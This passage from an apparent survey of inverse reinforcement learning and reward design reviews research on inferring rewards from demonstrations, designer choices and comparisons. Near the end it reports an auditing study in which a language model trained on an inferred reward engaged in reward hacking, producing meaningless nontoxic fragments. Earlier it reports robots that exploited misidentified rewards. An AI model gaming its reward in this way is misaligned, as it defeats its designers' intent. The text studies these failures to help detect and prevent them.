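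Skalse and Abate note one such exclusion. The theorem does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome, because redistribution is then impossible. Abbeel and Ng's rewards depend only on the state, so the theorem does not cover them. But this rules out only one source of ambiguity, since B's weights still fail in the D and E example, where the rewards also depend only on the state.

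The theorem about discount factors has the same form. Suppose a behavioural model gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with discount factor γ₁, and let γ₂ be any other discount factor. Then every set of rewards that produce the same policy under γ₁ has a diameter of 1 under γ₂, provided that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

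Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour worth nothing. Under a second reward function, the detour gives −90 on the first step and 100 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is still worth −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the agent goes straight to its destination. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 5, so the agent takes it. As with the slippery grid, smaller changes need more extreme rewards to alter the agent's choice. For a change from 0.9 to 0.901, the first step's reward would have to be below −900. But discount factors are easy to get wrong, since researchers often pick them somewhat arbitrarily and a recording of an expert doesn't show the expert's discount factor.

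### A slightly wrong model of the expert

So far we have assumed that the algorithm has the correct model of how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Some errors in this model are harmless. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with the wrong β infers a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor, which does not change how it ranks policies. It also recovers the right optimal policies from any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if that expert is not Boltzmann-rational. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that assuming an optimal expert is not robust to any error in the behavioural model.

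A wrong discount factor can cause large errors in the inferred reward under all three models. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.95. By the theorem above, there are two rewards that lead this expert to behave identically but rank policies in almost opposite orders at 0.95. The algorithm infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward cannot be close to both. The same argument applies if the algorithm has slightly wrong transition probabilities. These are worst cases and do not show how large the error usually is.

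In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. The unpleasantness of the work is an input to the algorithm, which has to infer how much she values finishing. One version assumes that she is rational apart from random errors. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the outcome slightly worse. After she relaxes for six days, this version estimates with very high probability that finishing matters less to her than avoiding the work. When she does the task on the ninth day, it treats the whole sequence as random error and returns to roughly its initial estimate.

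The other version allows for hyperbolic discounting, a common model of procrastination in which people give extra weight to immediate costs. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. The first version predicted her behaviour correctly on most days, but an assistant that acted on its estimate from day six would help her to relax and let the deadline pass.

### Why good predictions are not enough

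Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring work will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that identifies the goal but makes a few mistakes about how the work leads to it could predict less accurately. But if the person could reach the goal without the boring work, the first system would still have them do it. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that the details of how people work usually reveal their goal, but note that simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models closer to the underlying mechanism.

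Fluri, Lang and colleagues state the general problem in the subtitle of a 2024 paper: *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. For example, suppose a learned reward is off by 0.01 on average over the data, and one situation makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. If all of the error is in that situation, the reward there is off by 10. If it is too high, a solver will favour policies that keep the agent in that situation permanently.

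The same calculation shows that regret is low when the average error is small compared with the share of the data that comes from the rarest situation the agent can reach. If every situation the agent can reach makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/p in any of them. The regret is then at most 2ε/p per step, because the reward can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. Demonstrations rarely meet this condition, because a good expert avoids many situations altogether.

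In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the problem on three simulated robot tasks. They learned rewards from preferences between pairs of runs, not from demonstrations. The true reward determined which run in each pair was better, so human error played no part. To produce runs of varying quality, they added different amounts of noise to a good policy. They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs, tested it on new pairs, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

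| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all the runs in the data approached the person's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, which made the signed difference even lower.

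Tien and colleagues ruled out a poor solver as the cause of these failures. On every task, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. For reaching, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4. The solver had therefore worked, but the learned reward was wrong in places the data did not cover.

Irrelevant features made this worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model's inputs also included the joints' angles and speeds. Removing these greatly improved the robot's performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in. This is a difficulty for Abbeel and Ng's designer, who has good reason to include many features so that the true reward is a weighted sum of them.

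The environment stayed the same in these experiments, but the policy reached states that the data did not cover. Abbeel and Ng's designer is better protected against this than someone who relies on test accuracy, because she watches the policy that the solver finds for each candidate's weights. She would have rejected the spinning arm at once. She loses this protection if she optimises a policy for the same weights in a new environment and does not watch the result.

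### Learning rewards that do transfer

Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out some wrong rewards. In the D and E example, an expert with the true weights would choose D. That choice excludes any weights that make the first feature worth less than a tenth of the second, including (0, 1).

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The algorithm chooses which environments to use when each demonstration is expensive and only a fixed set is available. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

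Their algorithm measures how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward changed in a particular direction. If the behaviour would not change, demonstrations there reveal nothing about that direction. If it would change a lot, a few demonstrations are enough, but an error in that direction also harms performance more when someone uses the reward there. A new demonstration is therefore most informative in the environments where the current estimate is most likely to fail. The algorithm first collects demonstrations in every environment in turn until it has a rough estimate. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment where there is most left to learn.

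Villin and colleagues prove that the largest regret across the available environments then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the algorithm collects. In their experiments, the algorithm learned equally transferable rewards from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the other methods needed, and its rewards worked better than the other methods' rewards in dynamics it had not seen.

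This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorems allow only one training environment and almost any reward. Villin and colleagues use several environments and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisy, with a noise level that is given to the algorithm. If the assumption about the expert is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Abbeel and Ng's method starts with one environment, so a designer cannot get these benefits by inspecting the existing candidates more carefully and has to collect more demonstrations.

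### When a wrong reward does little harm

Many applications do not need the expert's true reward. Skalse (2025), in a thesis also called *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if the aim is only to imitate the expert, it doesn't matter much whether the inferred reward matches the expert's intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. This applies to a designer who picks a car that drives well and keeps using its policy on the same kind of road.

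Re-optimising a wrong reward can also be safe if the new environment is similar enough. Suppose a small change to the training environment with A, B and C moves every policy's feature expectations by a distance of at most δ. If the designer keeps B as a fixed policy, its regret is at most 1.4δ, because B's value can fall by at most 0.71δ and the best available value can rise by at most the same amount. If she instead optimises a new policy for B's weights, that policy must still collect nearly as much of the second feature as B did, and its regret is at most 2.4δ. With δ = 0.05, these limits are 0.07 and 0.12, compared with a best value of about 0.5.

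Both limits are small, and the one for the fixed policy is smaller. The new environment with D and E was a much larger change. D lies 0.42 away from anything a policy could achieve in training, and it collects more of both features than an even mixture of A and B. When an environment offers an option that much better, a fixed policy cannot find it, and an agent with the wrong weights can fail to choose it.

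## Treating the designer's choice as evidence about the true reward

In the D and E example, the designer lost reward only when an agent took B's weights as a full statement of what she wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating the weights as an observation instead. A designer's choice of reward is evidence that the behaviour it produced in the training environment was good by her standards, but not evidence about situations that environment did not contain.

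A proxy reward is the reward the designer picks or writes. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

### From a choice to a belief

The method needs a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true weights w* chooses the proxy weights w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · μ(w̃)),

where μ(w̃) holds the feature expectations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The exponent is β times the true value of that behaviour. To get actual probabilities, one divides by the sum of this expression over every reward she could have chosen.

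β describes how good the designer is at choosing. If β is 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she becomes more likely to pick a proxy whose behaviour has the highest true value. She still makes mistakes, but the more true value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. With β = 5, she is e³ (about 20) times as likely to pick a candidate with a true value of 0.8 as one with a true value of 0.2.

Bayes' rule runs the model backwards. The belief in any possible true weights, after seeing the pick, is proportional to the prior belief in them times the probability that a designer with those weights would have made that pick. Suppose a designer with β = 5 chooses between A and B and picks B, and that three sets of true weights seemed equally likely beforehand:

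| Possible true weights | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking B | Belief after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The designer's choice nearly rules out (0.8, 0.2) but can't rule out (0.5, 0.5), under which A and B are equally good. Even if the designer were infallible, with infinite β, (0.5, 0.5) would still have a posterior probability of one third.

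That remaining third matters when the agent has to choose between D and E. An agent that takes B's weights literally picks E. An agent that maximises expected reward under the beliefs in the last column picks D, even though the most likely reward function favours E, because D's expected reward is 0.67 and E's is 0.57. Picking D over E loses 0.1 if the true weights are (0, 1) and gains at least 0.45 under either of the other weightings. The result depends on the prior, and an agent that started out nearly certain of (0, 1) would still pick E.

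The sum over alternatives takes the most computation. When a designer writes her own reward, the alternatives are all the rewards she might have written, and the agent would have to solve a planning problem for each. Abbeel and Ng's candidates form a short list, and the loop has already solved the planning problem for each one. For the general case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over all possible runs of the agent. This turns the calculation into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent proceeds as if it had received β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. Under this second approximation, a designer who picks B has in effect supplied β extra demonstrations of B.

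### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The true reward favours reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, so the imaginary designer, Alice, never thinks about lava. The test map is 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version the robot has a feature for lava, but every weight on that feature leads to the same behaviour in training. Alice's choice therefore doesn't change the robot's prior belief about the lava weight.

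Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike, the average lava weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross lava as readily as one with no penalty for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights from its belief and plan the route that does best under the worst of them. They found it more robust to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. The step-by-step method needs only one set of weights in the sample that penalises lava, rather than a single set that is the worst case for every terrain at once.

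A robot that plans for the worst case also needs a reference point, because rewards only show how options compare. Suppose one sampled reward rates option 1 higher than option 2 by 5, and another rates it lower by 1. If option 2 is set to zero, option 1 has a worst case of −1, so the robot takes option 2. If option 1 is set to zero instead, option 2 has a worst case of −5, so the robot takes option 1. In the tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on routes like those it took in training.

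The experiment had four versions, each scored by the share of runs that entered lava. In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training, but on the test map one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target on which both agreed. The last two versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers for each cell. Alice's reward came either from a linear fit to those numbers or from a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than a literal one, and reliably avoided it when it had simple features for terrain. The classifier version was harder for both robots because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

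Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's caution would also make it avoid something good but unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer further questions. They also note that their model treats the designer's errors as independent and that they ran no studies with people. The designer's rewards were either random or fixed in advance by the researchers.

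### Comparing second-best options

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the software ask the designer further questions. She picks from a small set of candidate rewards, and the software updates its belief with the formula above, then chooses the next set to make her next answer as informative as possible.

They explain why this helps with an assistant that books flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, which is a flight with an overnight leg. These three flights fit their account:

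| Price | Layover | Red-eye | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | 10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | 13 |

Alice first penalises only the price, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for layovers, and stops when the assistant picks the $7 flight, which is the one she wants. But she has forgotten to penalise red-eyes. Later, offered a $5 red-eye and a $7 daytime flight, both nonstop, the assistant books the red-eye, which she likes less.

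Inverse reward design can't repair this from her final reward. Since the $7 flight is best, avoiding a red-eye is worth at most $6 to her, or the $8 flight would have been better. But she might not mind red-eyes at all. So the software offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One penalises only the price and picks the $6 flight, while the other also penalises red-eyes and picks the $8 flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, which shows that avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her. The assistant now has a range of $2 to $6, which is enough to book the daytime flight.

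Her top choice had not revealed her view of red-eyes because the layover alone was enough to decide it. In Abbeel and Ng's procedure, the designer also doesn't rank the candidates she rejects. A full ranking of 16 candidates, which she could give by comparing two at a time, conveys up to 44 bits, compared with 4 for a single pick.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question, one of which is the discrete query, a short list of complete reward functions. The designer can answer it by watching the policies they produce, as Abbeel and Ng's designer does. The software draws the lists from a pool of about 100 rewards and computes their policies in advance so that she doesn't have to wait. The pool can be small because many rewards lead to the same policy, so discarding most rewards loses few behaviours.

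Long lists of very different policies are hard to judge, so the other kind of question, a feature query, lets the designer set only one or a few weights, for example with sliders. The software chooses which weights the designer sets and fixes the values of the rest.

It chooses questions by expected information gain, which is

H(answer | question) − average over possible true rewards of H(answer | question, true reward),

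where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the software can't predict her answer. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty which would remain even if it knew her true reward, because she is unsure herself. Suppose two true rewards are equally likely. If she would pick the first option 95 per cent of the time under one of them and 5 per cent of the time under the other, the first term is 1 bit, the second is 0.29, and the question is worth 0.71 bits. If the options tie under both rewards, her answer is just as unpredictable, but the question is worth nothing.

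The software starts with one random reward and keeps adding whichever reward raises the information gain most, because checking every possible list would take too long. In the tests, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists.

Those tests used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights described by 20 random features. In the other, it moved around a grid containing 20 objects, some "hot" and worth approaching and others "cold". Each run had one training environment and 20 questions, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments after every answer. Repeated choices from the complete set of rewards did better at first because they quickly identified the best training behaviour, but later choices added little information. Randomly chosen short lists overtook them after as few as five questions. Actively chosen lists of five did much better than random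 ones, especially later, when a random question was unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remained. Feature queries worked well even with a single free weight.

In another test, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while every question still used a weighted sum of features. The method could infer the quadratic reward from the answers. When the researchers built in the false assumption that the true reward was also a weighted sum, the method ended up with little uncertainty but still performed badly in new environments.

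### When the designer does not choose as the model assumes

These tests simulated every answer with the same formula that the method uses to interpret answers, and with the same value of β (0.5). The results therefore show that the questions are informative if designers choose in exactly this way, but they can't show that people do choose this way.

The formula treats errors as independent, in which case later answers tend to correct earlier ones. The studies of unaided choice give some reason to doubt this assumption. Many of Booth's participants made the same error of judging states one at a time, and Solomon's participants erred in a predictable direction when they watched an unrepresentative board.

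Repeated errors of this kind are much more harmful than random ones. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.2), the only alternative is (0.2, 0.8), and a misleading run makes the designer prefer B. With β = 5, that answer favours the wrong weights by 20 to 1. If three questions involve the same misunderstanding, the odds rise to about 8,100 to 1, and a cautious planner that samples from this belief will almost never draw the true weights. Assuming a lower β would slow this shift, but Mindermann and colleagues note that if β is too low, too little is learned from good answers.

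Theoretical results leave open how much a wrong model of the human will distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases in human behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They chose the biases deliberately as worst cases, so the proportional bound is probably the better guide where its conditions hold.

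Assuming the right kind of error seems to matter more than getting its exact size right. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that when people are short-sighted, assuming their errors are random makes inference far worse. Assuming the wrong degree of short-sightedness still gives much better results than assuming random errors. A rough description of designers' typical mistakes could therefore be enough to make their choices informative. Booth's participants had a habit of judging states one at a time, and a method that allowed for this might learn something useful from their rewards.

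The software can also be wrong about what the designer was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, where her choice looks like the worst available option under her true reward, the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Small queries help because the five options are on record, whereas nobody knows which alternatives Alice considered when she writes a reward of her own. The software can still be wrong about her options if she watches only two of the five policies.

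No set of candidate rewards can show how Alice values a feature that is missing from the training map. If the map has no lava, for example, rewards that differ only in the value they give lava lead to the same behaviour, so Alice has to see a map with lava before her choices can reveal her view of it.

### Designing a reward for each environment

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) ask the designer for a separate reward for each training environment, which has to work only there. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every environment, but fixing the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. The method treats each reward as separate evidence about the same true weights and multiplies the probabilities.

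In the running example, suppose the designer who picked B also supplies a reward for the second environment, and it leads to D rather than E. With β = 5, the probability of the weights (0, 1) falls from 0.64 to 0.43, while that of (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.32 to 0.52 and that of (0.8, 0.2) from 0.03 to 0.05. The two rewards may contain conflicting numbers, but together they are evidence for weights that explain both choices.

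Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. Thirty people used sliders to set the reward weights for a gridworld with five training maps. Sixty set four weights for a robot arm that had to move past a table, a vase and a person. Everyone designed both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. Averaged over the two studies, designing separately took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. People also found it much easier. In the gridworld, they rated its speed and ease at 5.49, compared with 2.35 for designing a single reward.

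The single reward went straight to the robot without inference, so part of that gain could have come from the inference rather than the separate design. When the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward, its regret fell, but designing separately still did significantly better.

Three follow-up studies, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps. It worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features, such as three or four out of five. With two or all five features, the methods performed about the same. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

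In the follow-ups, when many rewards produced the right behaviour in an environment, people found one faster, but the resulting regret was higher because their choice ruled out fewer possible true rewards. An environment where the designer succeeds quickly may therefore give the software very little information about the true reward.

Unlike the simulated answers above, these choices came from real people, but their task was easier than a designer's. The researchers showed them the path the robot should follow, and they only had to find weights that reproduced it. A designer may first have to decide what the path should be, including how close the arm should pass to the vase.

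### Looking for environments where the reward fails

Ratner and colleagues chose the environments in advance, whereas *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses software to find them. The designer writes a reward, the software proposes a new environment, she sees what behavior the reward produces there and revises it, and the process repeats. The software picks the environment that should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Finding the most revealing board in Solomon's experiment required the true weights, but this method needs only the belief inferred from the rewards she has already written.

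Their test was a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, and the software could place the cars and cones in about 274,000 ways. With simulated designers, the environments it proposed led to lower regret than random ones or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful proposals looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

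They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for the driving they preferred. No true reward existed for these preferences, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding or leaving the road. The software's proposals led to the fewest violations in new environments. The experts also rated how badly the car drove in each proposed environment, and the software found more failures than the crowded-road rule did. In several of the failures the experts rated worst, the car just missed another vehicle and so broke none of the seven rules.

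Violation counts are a rough substitute for what an expert wants, and experts from the researchers' own institution are probably better at this than most designers. The method also depends on a supply of realistic environments. If the car later meets something the simulator can't produce, the designer will have the same problem Alice had with the lava. Each new proposal took about four minutes to compute.

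### Comparing runs instead of writing weights

All these methods still require people to set weights, which many find hard. With other methods, people only judge which of two runs is better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a reward that the designer has written. People compare runs of a policy trained on that reward with runs of a reference policy, and the method changes the reward only where it was too high. This targets failures like the spinning robot arm in Tien's experiments.

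*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses both the runs and the environment. The software draws several sets of reward weights from its current belief, keeps the ones that differ most, and works out the best run under each. It then shows the person the pair of runs whose comparison should be most informative. An outer search changes the environment, for example by moving the objects on a table, to make the comparison more informative still. Each run is optimal for some reward that could still be the true one, so the person is comparing two candidates much like Abbeel and Ng's.

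They tested this on 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. In the tabletop task, a robot carried coffee and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the navigation task, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The score was the correlation between the learned reward and the researchers' reward, and the table gives the medians:

| How the software chose the runs | Tabletop | Navigation |
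|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random runs in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Runs based on the current average estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but CRED's other advantages were. Participants found its questions easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other methods. Random runs had done well in simulated navigation, but people found them hard to interpret, which the simulation could not have shown because simulated people don't have this difficulty.

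The lower score in navigation may partly reflect the small number of questions, since simulated users needed about 16 answers there. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers told participants which surfaces to avoid, but the true reward also contained exact trade-offs, such as a penalty for asphalt two and a half times the penalty for grass. A participant who followed the instructions but assumed different trade-offs would have lost points.

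*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that tells the person what each question is about, without changing the environment. The method starts from demonstrations that taught some features well and neglected others. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a mug might keep it away from the laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to a person. The method keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then uses the usual information-gain rule to pick comparisons that differ on the neglected features, and asks the person, in a short explanation, to concentrate on those features.

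In simulation, discarding the misleading part of the evidence improved the robot's performance after five questions by an average of 13 per cent over the standard method. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Twelve people then tried both the standard and corrected starting beliefs, each with and without explanations, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. The corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both improved it most. Explanations also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

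The people in this study gave real answers, but the demonstrations were simulated, and the researchers told the software which feature those demonstrations had neglected. In practice, the software would have to identify the neglected feature itself, and if it treated a well-taught feature as neglected, it would discard good evidence.

In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance fell as the questions continued. Answers about only the distance to the person don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the software learns, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

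## Rules that choose a reward or policy without a designer

All the methods in the previous section need a designer who can answer questions. Abbeel and Ng's alternative does without one. The agent follows the random mixture described earlier, picking one policy at the start of each run. A quadratic program sets the shares λᵢ so that the mixture's feature expectations come as close as possible to the expert's:

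minimise ‖μᴱ − Σ λᵢμᵢ‖, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

This method doesn't need anyone to judge the candidates because it assumes that the expert is good enough and that only the average reward matters. In the A, B and C example, the program gives A and B a share of one half each. Suppose the expert collects half of each feature on every run, and the true weights are (0.8, 0.2). The expert earns 0.5 every time, while the agent earns 0.8 on half of its runs and 0.2 on the others. Both average 0.5, so a company with a thousand delivery robots might not care about the difference, but someone taking a single ride would.

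The agent could instead choose each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. There is always a policy of this kind with the same feature expectations as the mixture, and it doesn't commit a whole run to one candidate. Either way, the agent does only about as well as the expert on average.

### Beating the expert when the signs are known

Syed and Schapire remove this ceiling by asking for one more piece of knowledge, which is whether each feature is good or bad. The designer defines the features so that more of each is never worse, for example by counting the time spent on the road instead of off it. The true weights are then positive or zero, and scaling makes them add up to 1. The rule is to find the mixture ψ that achieves

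max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μᴱ].

This rule is a game in which one player picks a mixture of policies and an opponent picks the reward weights that make it look worst relative to the expert. The value of the game can't be negative, because some policy does at least as well as the expert for any fixed weights, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of play doesn't change the value.

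Suppose a clumsy expert has feature expectations (0.3, 0.4) in the A, B and C example. Abbeel and Ng's mixture matches them by playing A 30 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 30 per cent. The game's solution plays A 45 per cent of the time and B 55 per cent. It collects 0.15 more of each feature than the expert, so it beats the expert by 0.15 under every allowed set of weights. But if both features are actually bad, with weights (−0.5, −0.5), the game's solution earns −0.5 and the expert earns −0.35.

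To find such a mixture, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. After the last round, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found.

They tested it against the projection method in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

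| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-theoretic method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The car that learned from the fast expert still had 0.5 collisions per second, while the car trained without an expert had none. This follows from the definition of the game. The opponent can put all the weight on speed, which makes any car slower than the expert score worse, so the learner has to drive at top speed. No car can drive faster than that, so the value of this game is zero. Collisions did fall from 1.1 per second to 0.5, but the theorem does not guarantee that reduction.

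The bad expert was trying to crash, but the algorithm overrode this aim because whoever defined the features had already decided that crashing is bad. A designer who rejects the nasty car makes the same judgement, but after seeing it drive. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature should raise or lower the reward, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the value of the game to zero, and the method goes back to imitating the expert.

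### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures can match the expert's feature expectations equally well. Suppose the A, B and C example also has a policy F that collects half of each feature on every run, as the expert does. Playing F alone matches the expert, as does playing A and B half the time each, or any blend of these two strategies. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution over runs with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to uniform that still matches the expert. In this example, that means playing A, B and F one third of the time each.

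When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution gives each run a probability proportional to exp(w · f), where f holds the run's feature totals, so runs with equal reward are equally likely and probability grows exponentially with reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights w until the expected feature totals equal the expert's. Later work on maximum causal entropy extended the idea to actions with random outcomes.

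Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for noisy, real navigation and driving data. They used it to infer a driver's destination from part of a route, a task that needs a distribution over routes. They also claim the same performance guarantees as earlier methods, and these guarantees follow from matching the feature expectations.

The method chooses a reward by assuming that the expert does more valuable things more often. This assumption can give the wrong reward when the expert is clumsy. In the clumsy expert example, the shares of A, B and C are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and the weights that produce them are 0 for the first feature and 0.29 for the second. The first feature gets zero weight because the expert does A exactly as often as C, which collects nothing. If C is what happens when the expert fumbles, that weight is wrong. Syed and Schapire's rule avoids this error only because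 someone has specified in advance that the first feature is good.

### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their method doesn't choose a reward at all. It starts from a prior belief over reward functions and updates it on each action in the demonstrations, assuming that the expert is Boltzmann-rational:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))].

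Here Q is the action's value under the reward R. The product is over the demonstrated actions, and the sum is over all actions available in the same state. The previous section applied the same reasoning to a designer's choices. In this case the evidence comes from the expert, so the prior and the behavioural model replace the designer in choosing a reward.

An agent usually acts on this belief by planning with the average reward under it. Lazzati and Metelli show that this minimises average regret. The best achievable value under each reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimising average regret means maximising the policy's average value. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward.

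The mean doesn't show how much the rewards differ. An action certain to be worth 1 has the same mean as one equally likely to be worth 21 or −19, and a designer would want to know which one she was approving.

### Auditing a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models to find out what they learned to favour in training. They trained copies of small open models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and used these copies as the experts. For each prompt, they paired the expert's reply with the original model's reply and inferred a reward that would explain the difference. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers a model computes internally from the text.

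They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the belief after each round as the prior for the next. They then trained the original model on the mean reward from each round. The mean from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which were nontoxic but meaningless. From the second round on, the replies were readable, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

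In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked which signal best detected the affected replies. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen affected reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Signal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Toxicity score of the reply | 0.55–0.58 |
| Mean inferred reward | 0.63–0.71 |
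| Variance of the inferred reward | 0.86–0.88 |

The mean therefore leaves out most of the warning, but the variance may largely measure how unusual a text is rather than whether the reward is wrong for that text. For a reward that is linear in the features, the variance grows with the size of the feature values, so its correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data is close to what the formula would produce anyway.

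The reported fall in uncertainty should also be treated with some caution. Bou and colleagues found a far narrower belief after five rounds than after a single round, but accuracy was almost the same, at about 75 per cent of pairs. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same belief whether the data arrive together or in parts, so if both versions used the same pairs, the extra confidence came from the approximation, not the evidence. The approximation also ignores correlations between the weights, which tends to make a belief look more certain than it should.

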